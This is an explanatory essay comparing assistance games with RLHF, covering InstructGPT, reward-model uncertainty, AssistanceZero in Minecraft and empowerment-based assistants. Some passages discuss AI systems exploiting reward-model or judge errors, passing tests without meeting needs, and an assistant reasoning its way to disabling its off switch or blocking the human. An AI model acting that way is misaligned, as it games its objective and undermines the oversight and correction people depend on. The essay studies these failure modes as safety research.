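Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, though results on Atari games were more mixed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

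Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2. They built the reward model on the language model, so it started with some grasp of English, and asked people to pick the best of four passages. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful or a descriptive style. With 60,000 choices, it learned to summarise articles mostly by copying whole sentences from them.

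A model that only maximises a predicted reward soon produces high-scoring gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model they started from. With λ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

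For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training and found the system very hard to run, because a bug in any part broke the whole process. By the time they identified a careless labeller, that person's choices might already have affected the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then repeating the cycle. Separating learning from acting, which Shah and colleagues criticised in 2020, was therefore partly a way to make training easier to run.

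The researchers also had a real case of the sign error in Carey's examples. A code change reversed the reward but kept the text natural. Labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as a Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Such a switch works whatever the model's objective is.

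OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3 and its customers' requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About forty contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the language model, with a penalty like the one above. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

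### What developers have added since

Human comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward. A developer can write down principles and have a second language model judge which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as "constitutional AI". The judge's prompt can be simple. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives the judge a conversation, two possible answers and one principle, and tells it to reply only "A" or "B" based on that principle, regardless of the answers' other qualities.

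For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running tests on code. Developers have relied heavily on rewards computed this way since the "reasoning" models of late 2024 and early 2025. A calculation can also rank answers to less clear-cut questions. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model how far new evidence should change its estimate of a probability, and prefers the answer closer to the result given by Bayes' rule. It trains the model on these rankings by direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

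Developers publish few details of how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much each method contributes. The formal problem has changed less than the sources of reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) still describes alignment as maximising an expected score while staying close to a base model.

None of these additions brings the training closer to an assistance game. In inverse reward design, the machine treats a written objective as evidence of what the designer wants and remains uncertain about cases she didn't foresee. When a judge applies a written principle, however, its verdict becomes the reward. An automatic check is even further from an assistance game, because it is the kind of fixed objective Russell warned about. This does little harm if the question is whether 391 is prime, but code can pass every test and still not do what its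 user needs.

### The two methods part by part

The table compares an assistance game with RLHF as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT.

| | Assistance game | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The human and the assistant, in the same world | The model writes answers and paid labellers rank them |
| What is hidden | The human's θ, and the assistant never sees the reward | The labellers' standard, but the model receives a score for every answer |
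| What counts as evidence | Anything the human does, including reaching for the off switch | Example answers and rankings |
| Whether uncertainty is kept | Yes, as a belief that guides every action | No, the reward model gives one score |
| When learning stops | Only when the game ends | The reward model is fixed while the policy trains, and the policy is fixed on release |

The right-hand column leaves out the person who asks the question. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons came from a single labeller to save money. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to these labellers, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who supplied the prompts, not to human values in general.

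Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a speech for his sister's wedding. In an assistance game, the assistant would ask about the sister if the answer was likely to improve the speech enough to justify the delay. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after one response, so the reward model scored a question on its own, and the training could not credit it for a better speech later. The model might still learn to ask if labellers liked being asked.

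A released model can also adapt to what a user says in the conversation, and may in effect infer what the user wants. RLHF allows this but doesn't require the model to keep track of several possibilities for what the user wants, or to act cautiously when those possibilities call for different actions.

The reward model's probabilities are a poor substitute for a belief. If it gives two speeches equal scores, labellers may be evenly divided between them, or its training data may contain nothing similar. More labels would help only in the second case, and the scores don't show which case applies. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) adds that an assistant that learns while acting can reduce its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions. A reward model, by contrast, has to be good enough in every situation the policy might reach.

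### Comparisons as one kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how closely the two approaches are related. They treat almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options C. A "grounding" function ψ translates each option into something the robot might do. The probability of choosing c is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}.$$

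Suppose a robot is heading for a rug and its owner switches it off. She could press the switch, which translates into "the robot stops here and stays", or do nothing, which translates into "the robot carries on". If stopping is worth 0, crossing the rug is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, and β is 1, she presses the switch 88% of the time when crossing is bad and 12% of the time when it is good. After one press, the robot should therefore be 88% sure that she doesn't want it on the rug.

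Demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions fit the same formula with different options and groundings. For RLHF, C holds the two answers and ψ leaves them unchanged. With β at 1, this is exactly the reward model's rule, though Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one response in ten is random, since people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. They had already written that their work could be seen as an instance of the CIRL framework in which the human may only state preferences, but they described their basic approach as that of Akrour and co-workers, who had published it by 2012. The shared formula therefore doesn't show that RLHF grew out of assistance games.

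The formula describes only how a person's choice depends on her reward. It has no term for the robot's beliefs, so it doesn't model a person who chooses in order to teach the robot, and it doesn't determine what the robot should do while it is still unsure of the reward. Jeon and colleagues note that a full Bayesian update is often intractable and that researchers may settle for the single reward that fits best, as RLHF does.

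RLHF also gives people fewer ways to respond. An owner who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain what was wrong, which suggests that stopping it mattered more. Jeon and colleagues call this a "meta-choice" and propose that robots learn from it too. A labeller who can only rank answers makes no such choice. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later. InstructGPT used the same order, but its designers fixed it in advance, whereas the robot in the experiments could work it out from its belief about the reward.

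### Researchers who like the framework and don't use it

Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He compares them with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which Shah calls poetry in English. Both describe a good result but not how to build a machine that achieves it. Shah thinks an engineer can't work that out without knowing where the machine's abilities will come from.

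Deep learning searches through an enormous number of possible programs, in the form of settings for a network's weights, and keeps one that does well on the training examples. For an assistance game's safety argument to apply, that program, which is the intelligent part of the system, would have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by observing them. But training constrains only how the program behaves on the training examples. Many programs behave the same way on those examples, and only some of them reason like the assistant in an assistance game.

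Suppose two networks always ask before deleting files during training, one because it is unsure what the user wants and the other because it was rewarded for asking about files. If they are later given control of a bank account, the first has a reason to ask before emptying it, but the second may not. Nobody can currently tell which network is which by reading the weights. Shah would be keen to work on assistance games if general AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search. He would also want a large part of the field to pursue them if their only drawback were narrow safety margins.

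Chan's judgment is harsher and includes his own work. In 2026 he wrote that nobody in AI safety had really built on his 2019 paper about assisting people who are still learning what they like. By 2022, the default was to train against a reward model, in a much cruder form than his paper had proposed. No human acted alongside the machine, and the method did not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. He thought that assistance games had been too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory, and that people had largely abandoned such formalisms for good reason.

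Chan's project illustrates the computational difficulty of assistance games. In the 2016 game, the assistant needs a belief about the human's tastes, θ. In Chan's version, the human is also uncertain about her tastes, so the assistant needs a belief about her belief, which is far larger. A standard POMDP solver took hours even on some small examples. Chan and colleagues instead simulated the human and trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so that it could track her learning without an explicit belief. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI also used for GPT-2 and InstructGPT.

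Chan's complaint about application has strong support, because the leading language models are not trained as assistance games. His judgement of the theory is more open to dispute, because researchers kept working on it and proved several of the results on hidden information, misspecification and repeated play between 2024 and 2026. But most of these results show where the original guarantees fail, so they don't answer his doubt about whether the formalism helps anyone build something.

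### How well the explanations hold up

Many people chose to use reward models over several years, and the published record supports some of Shah and Chan's reasons for that choice better than others. None of the main RLHF papers compared the method with an assistant that keeps a belief about its user. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, models trained only on example answers, and models trained on public collections of language tasks.

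Reward models saved human time. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid asking a person to judge everything the agent did. Using a reward model cut the human effort by roughly a factor of a thousand. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on two million episodes with at most 60,000 human labels. An assistance game, in which a person takes part in every episode, would have required two million sessions.

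A designer can simulate the human instead, as Chan and colleagues did, but then has to supply a model of how people behave and what they want. Labelling took less human time than involving a real person throughout training, but it still took a lot. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) calculated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Still, the papers explicitly give saving human time as a reason for using a reward model, so this is the best-documented explanation.

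**Fit with gradient training.** Christiano and colleagues described a practical advantage of reward models. Once the model supplies rewards, they wrote, "we are left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem", and any suitable algorithm will do. Shah's deeper argument concerns what training can guarantee. It applies to RLHF as well, since nobody specifies how a network trained on comparisons reasons either. The argument therefore better explains why the theorems about assistance games don't carry over to trained networks than why developers preferred reward models.

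Gradient training can produce a network that behaves like an assistant, at least in small worlds. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents collected objects on a grid. Each object of the right kind earned both agents a point, and any other object lost them both a point. Only one agent, the "principal", knew which kind was right. By the end of training, the assistant was earning nearly all of the shared reward, so it had learned to work out the task from the principal and do it. The experiment doesn't show how such an assistant would behave in a situation unlike its training.

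A language model pretrained on much of the internet needs little feedback to change its behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues needed only thousands of comparisons to teach a model a style. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training examples were in English. It often answered in English, however, and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted those groups' choices 72.4% of the time and a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. These results suggest that the feedback selected behaviour the network was already capable of.

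Some researchers go further and say that such networks already represent what people intend, so nobody needed to write down a prior over rewards. That would explain a lot, but it is conjecture, because the same results would follow if the networks had only learned what helpful answers look like.

Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and most of the prompts came from customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for these customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. They also warned that companies might not adopt a method that made models worse at other tasks. The results gave companies good reasons to keep using RLHF, and ChatGPT's success later in 2022 gave competitors a reason to copy it. But researchers had settled on reward models by 2017, when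 there was nothing to sell, so commercial results can't explain the original choice. We can only infer how far commercial success then drew people away from alternatives.

Shah himself does not work on such algorithms because they need an explicit probability distribution over a huge space of possible rewards, and he knows of no good technique for this. The 2017 method accounted for a little uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, used their average as the reward, and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most. They called this way of choosing clips a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random.

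Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among language reward models could reveal their errors. They made several copies of one pretrained model, gave each a different random final layer, and trained them all on human comparisons of summaries. Choosing new comparisons by how much the copies disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. In a second test, where they knew the correct probabilities and could measure each model's error, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the copies were too similar because all had started from the same pretrained network. If so, the pretraining that lets a model learn from few labels also makes it harder to tell when the model is wrong.

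Later work did better by using several reward models and lowering an answer's score when they disagreed. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 6 and 0. Both average 5, but a penalty for disagreement can make the trainer prefer the first. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found this kind of caution highly effective at stopping a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that it reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because all the models can make the same mistake about answers far from their training data, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

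Using several reward models also takes more memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid with an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds a small component to a reward model with about nine billion parameters. The component takes an extra number from 0 to 100 as input and changes the reward accordingly, so one network can give many different rewards to the same answer. The researchers use these differences to choose which answers people should compare. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) approximates a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's behaviour, to help people check the model.

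Shah's explanation therefore has good support for 2022 and less for 2026. But in all this work, developers use the uncertainty to choose labels, temper a score or audit a model, whereas an assistance game needs the assistant itself to use its uncertainty to decide whether to act, ask or stop. Some researchers who still want to build assistants have given up on inferring rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls the need to model a person's reward the key challenge for assistance games, and instead trains an assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next.

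### Russell's bet on other kinds of AI

Scott Alexander wrote in 2022 that gradient training had no natural place for uncertainty about human wishes. Russell replied that this was true only of systems based on deep learning. According to Alexander's paraphrase in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program, because the combination works better or because designers want it for safety. Russell's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which uses neural networks to guide a conventional search through possible moves.

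Yudkowsky granted that such programs appear to pursue simple goals in worlds whose rules their programmers fully know, but he doubted that this would carry over to the real world. A programmer who wants paperclips can define the goal in terms of a webcam's image, but the machine may then produce the right image instead of making paperclips. An assistance game has to refer to what a person wants, which is even less accessible to a camera.

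Events since then have given Russell limited support. Researchers at Berkeley have combined tree search with neural networks to play a much larger assistance game than those of 2016, though only in simulation. The leading general systems instead plan mostly by writing out their reasoning in text, and developers connect them to ordinary software, such as search tools, code interpreters and proof checkers. Designers can program those tools, but the network still learns the planning itself, which contains no separate objective that a designer could replace with a belief about θ.

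## Whether assistance games can be solved at a useful scale

Before engineers can use an assistance game to build an assistant, they have to find a good policy for it, and the number of candidates grows very quickly. Take the simplest game, with a single round. The human has one of N possible preferences and picks one of M_H actions. The assistant sees her action and picks one of its own M_A actions. Her policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each of her actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count the possible pairs of policies:

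$$M_H^{N}\cdot M_A^{M_H}.$$

| Preferences (N) | Human actions (M_H) | Assistant actions (M_A) | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 729 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9,765,625 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10²⁰ |

A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need more than 3,000 years for the last row. It is faster to search only the assistant's policies, because once one is fixed, the best human policy is easy to find. For each preference, the human takes whichever action leads to the best result. The last row then has 10¹⁰ assistant policies to check, which a computer can manage, but with 20 actions on each side there are about 10²⁶. In a longer game, the assistant's response can also depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of policies grows much faster.

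### Planning without listing the human's plans

The 2016 paper turns the game into a POMDP by introducing an imaginary coordinator, but the coordinator still has to choose among all the human's plans in every round. In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed this step with a modified version of this method.

Their method plans backwards from the last round. At each stage it considers a conditional plan for the assistant, such as "prepare meat now, then add bread if she adds bread and tomatoes if she adds tomatoes". Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate what each of her actions would be worth to her if the assistant followed this plan. It keeps only the best one for each θ:

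$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

Here s combines the state of the world with θ, and α_σ(s) is the value of following plan σ from there. The plan starts with the action a^R and continues with v(a^H) after the human does a^H. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, this replaces the 59,049 plans with 30 calculations for each state of the world, three for each value of θ.

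Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. For a human who makes mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over the actions she might take.

In a cooking game with two ingredients and two possible recipes, the update cut the time for an exact solution from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three recipes, the time fell from over six minutes to 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The same idea also improved approximate methods, and one of the games solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

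The games were smaller than that number suggests, because the states were mostly different quantities of ingredients and the assistant had only a handful of recipes to tell apart. In a second test, a human and a rover collected rocks on Mars. The map had 25 squares and four rocks, each player moved at most two squares per turn, and the computation took up to two hours.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one that solved the assistance game and one that used ordinary IRL. The first robot was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes. Averaged over all the tasks, its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the twelve preferred the first robot, but the researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught, which may have influenced their answers.

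In 2019 Rohin Shah still called assistance games "extremely intractable to solve". He wrote that it was hard to use deep reinforcement learning to learn a person's preferences and coordinate with her at the same time, so attempts to scale up the whole game ended up with environments that needed little strategy. He suggested working separately on learning preferences from comparisons or demonstrations, without a second player, and on coordinating with a human whose goal the machine already knows.

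Shah, Micah Carroll and others studied the second part in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Agents trained with copies of themselves did badly with partners who behaved like people. In a competitive game, a strategy that works against the best possible opponent will do at least as well against anyone else. A cooperative strategy has no such guarantee, because even a good plan can fail when the partner does something unexpected.

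### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) returned to the full assistance game in *AssistanceZero*. The eight Berkeley researchers, who included Russell and Dragan, built a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment.

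The reward parameter θ is the blueprint. If d(s, θ) is the number of blocks that someone would still have to place or break to finish the house, the reward for a step from s to s′ is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta),$$

so a correct action earns 1 and a harmful one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but describes the reward correctly.) The houses came from an existing collection that people had made in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some of them back for testing.

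There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. No computer can store a separate probability for each house, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how likely each type of block is to belong at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers. These numbers can't represent some beliefs, such as "the walls are either all brick or all wood", but they are enough to work out an action's expected reward, because each action affects only one location.

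The researchers first tried PPO, which could build a house when it knew the blueprint but was almost useless as an assistant. Early in training, it placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to do nothing. The reward was also very noisy, because it included the results of the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point.

PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra credit for choosing the right type. But the human and the assistant then no longer shared a reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues warned that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

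Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, whose search needs to know what each move will lead to and how good the result is. In an assistance game, the first depends on what the human does next and the second depends on θ. AssistanceZero's network predicts both, and as in AlphaZero it also suggests moves and estimates future reward. Before each move, the program repeats the following search:

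1. It picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the new state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over what the network expects the blueprint to contain.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet examined, and uses the network's estimate of the reward from there on.

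The program did this 100 times per move in training and usually chose the move it had tried most often. After each batch of games, it adjusted the network to match the moves the search had chosen, the rewards that followed, the real blueprints and the human's actions. The network also needed a memory of earlier moves, because without one the assistant made no net contribution to the house.

### The simulated humans and the real ones

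Training took about eight million moves, far too many for real people, so the assistant needed a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated partners. Two learned to maximise the reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. These two predicted people's actions poorly and worked much too fast, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people.

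Other simulated humans learned by imitating five people in 18 recorded sessions. They predicted individual actions better but made small errors that added up, and the best of them had finished only 17% of the task after five minutes. Combining imitation with tree search raised this to 44%, very close to the figure for real people. Assistants trained with these combined models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. This result is important because the research programme has so often assumed Boltzmann-rational humans.

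The table shows how the assistants did with two of the simulated humans, averaged over 1,000 houses that were not used in training.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
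| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and search | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The training of the pretrained and fine-tuned assistants was modelled on how companies train language models. The pretrained one learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games and acted only when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The fine-tuned one then learned to copy an experienced player who had played the assistant in nine of the recorded sessions.

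This comparison favours AssistanceZero, which had millions of moves of practice and trained with the same simulated human used in the test, while the fine-tuned assistant had nine sessions to copy. The experiment also had no RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explained that more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard for anyone to judge whether a single step to the left is better than a step up. That is a fair reason for leaving RLHF out, but without it the experiment can't show that assistance games are better than the method they are supposed to replace.

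The study with real people is more convincing. Each of 16 participants built one house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and the participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human player. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. A caption in the paper generously describes AssistanceZero as "nearly as helpful" as the human player, but the main text acknowledges a sizeable gap.

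The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants most. When it had built the walls too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this; it used the broken block as evidence about the blueprint, as the theory had predicted since 2016.

The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose each move directly. This complicates Russell's hope that future systems would combine deep learning with explicit planning. Training required the belief about the blueprint, but the finished assistant could work without it, so Shah's doubt about trained networks applies here too. The network behaves like a player of the assistance game on houses similar to those in its training, but no theorem guarantees that it will do so on other houses.

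### From blocks to conversations

AssistanceZero does not use language, and Laidlaw and colleagues discuss language models only as future work. They propose a game in which the actions are the two players' chat messages and θ is a written task description that only the human can see. One language model plays the human, and another judges at the end whether the conversation has accomplished the task. An assistant trained this way would get credit for a question that led to a better answer three messages later, which InstructGPT's training could not give. For programming, θ could be a set of tests. If some of these were hidden from both the human and the assistant, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the human would never notice.

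This would remove one incentive to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would not fool a judge who had the task description. But the reward in a conversation is the judge's opinion, not a count of wrong blocks as in Minecraft, so the assistant can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The approach also depends on how well a language model can imitate a real user. The Minecraft experiments showed that a poor imitation produces a poor assistant, and what people want from a conversation varies much more than what they want built in Minecraft.

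Computation is another obstacle. Simulating a hundred futures for each of eight million moves takes roughly 800 million evaluations of a small network. The same amount of search with a large language model would take far more computation, although a method for conversations might need less search, or none.

### How close an efficient method can get

AssistanceZero works well in one game, but nobody has proved how close it comes to the best possible policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a simpler setting where they could prove how close policies come to the best one. In their setting, the single round from the start of this section repeats T times. The human's preference may change from round to round, and both players learn how best to work together.

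Efficient algorithms can provably bring the players' average reward to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The proof treats the assistant's policy as a menu that lists a response to each action the human might take, and she chooses the entry that suits her current preference. Improving one entry helps less when the others are already good. This property, called submodularity, often makes it possible to find a fairly good solution without checking every possible one.

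Suppose the human's action is only a signal, such as pressing one of two buttons, and the assistant responds by packing a picnic hamper. The human has six equally likely moods. Hamper A suits moods 1, 2 and 3, hamper B suits moods 4, 5 and 6, and hamper C suits moods 1, 2, 4 and 5. A greedy method assigns C to the first button because it suits the most moods, then assigns the second button the hamper that covers the most remaining moods. This covers five moods, while A and B together would cover all six.

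In games like this one, the greedy method can never do much worse. With k buttons, there is always some hamper that closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best solution. After k choices, the gap is therefore at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best solution's value. This is 25% for two buttons and about 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or 37%, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues needed a more elaborate method for the general game, in which the human's action also affects the reward, but it reaches the same 63%.

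No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum unless RP = NP. If RP equalled NP, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which very few computer scientists believe. The proof uses games like the one with the hampers. Choosing k hampers to cover as many moods as possible is a well-known problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. An algorithm that could always beat 63% in assistance games could also beat it in Feige's problem. This limit concerns the hardest games, and a method might still come much closer to the optimum in a game as regular as house-building.

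How strong the 63% guarantee is in practice depends on which outcome scores 0, because rewards run from 0 to 1 and the 63% is measured from 0. If 1 is a good breakfast and 0 is a slightly worse one, an assistant that reaches 63% does fairly well. But if 0 is a kitchen fire, the guarantee by itself would allow a fire on more than a third of mornings.

It can also take a very long time to apply. For players with no code agreed in advance, the bound on their total shortfall grows roughly as

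$$M_H^{5/4}\,M_A^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

If each player has ten actions, the bound after T rounds is 100 × T^(3/4), leaving out constants and logarithms. This is more than the players could earn in total until they have played 100 million rounds. If they agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions will signal a change of policy, the bound grows only with the square root of T, and the same calculation puts the threshold at about 40,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary.

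The theorems further assume that the sets of actions and preferences are finite. The running time may grow with the size of these sets, so an "efficient" algorithm may still be impractical for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints. The theorems also assume that the preferences for every round are fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and only two human actions, the players fall short of the best fixed policies by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The guarantee also excludes anyone whose tastes respond to what the assistant does, even if they are not adversarial.

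The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which is not allowed in the 2016 game. In the paper's simplest construction, it keeps a separate record for each action the human might take and learns which responses have recently produced high rewards. It has no prior over θ and no model of how people choose, so it avoids many of the errors that critics worry about. But the argument of the off-switch game depends on the assistant having a belief about θ, and this assistant has none. The human also has to follow an algorithm, in which she works out good policies for both players and changes hers only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. No experiment has tested how closely people follow such an algorithm on their own in such a game.

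Lazarski and Fisac restricted themselves to their action-separable games so that they could get exact solutions. In July 2026, they still described planning for assistance games in general as intractable while a robot is running.

### Assistants that increase what people can do

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton, avoids the hardest parts of the problem by increasing the human's influence over events. The paper measures this influence as her "empowerment":

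$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

Here s⁺ is the state of the world a random number of steps into the future. The expression is the mutual information between her action and that state, or how much someone would learn about the state by seeing what she does now.

Suppose a woman is in a hall with two doors, and a heavy box blocks one. She ends up in the same room whichever door she tries, so her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is zero. If a robot moves the box and she uses each door half the time, her choice determines where she goes, and her empowerment is one bit. The robot has helped her without learning which room she prefers.

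The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time. A neural network estimates the quantity from examples of which actions led to which later states. According to the paper, the method outperformed earlier ones on grids with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked.

Giving a person more influence doesn't always get her more of what she wants. The paper proves that maximising empowerment puts a lower limit on the human's average reward, but the proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that she can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so she is as likely to want a flooded kitchen as a clean one. Her empowerment also depends on what she actually does. If she always goes to the kitchen, her action reveals nothing new, so her empowerment is zero however well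 the house suits her.

An empowering assistant might still have a reason to leave its off switch alone, since a working switch gives the human influence over the future. This reason would remain even after the assistant had learned all it could about her preferences, whereas Yudkowsky objected that the reason in the original argument would disappear at that point. But switching the assistant off would also end its help, and if that reduced her later influence enough, the same reasoning would favour disabling the switch.

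*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers. These assistants often start well, then make a wrong guess and write a large block of code that the programmer has to repair. Asking her questions would help, but it would interrupt her. Ellis and colleagues instead trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when it reaches a real decision.

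The method needs only programs that people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to calculate the probability of the text that follows. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest stretch of that text whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%, the first three have a combined probability of 77%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 31%. The assistant learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

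In tests where a language model simulated the programmer, an assistant trained this way more than doubled the rate of correct solutions compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to compare it with a strong baseline, and 78% preferred it (p = 0.015). The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. People may simply like shorter and safer completions, which is useful to know whether or not empowerment explains the preference.

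In Minecraft, the pretrained assistant that acted only on high-confidence predictions hardly helped. Code contains far more easily predicted text, so an assistant of this kind can save a programmer a lot of typing, though not much thought, without inferring what she wants. It is trained to stop when she would need to think about what to write next.

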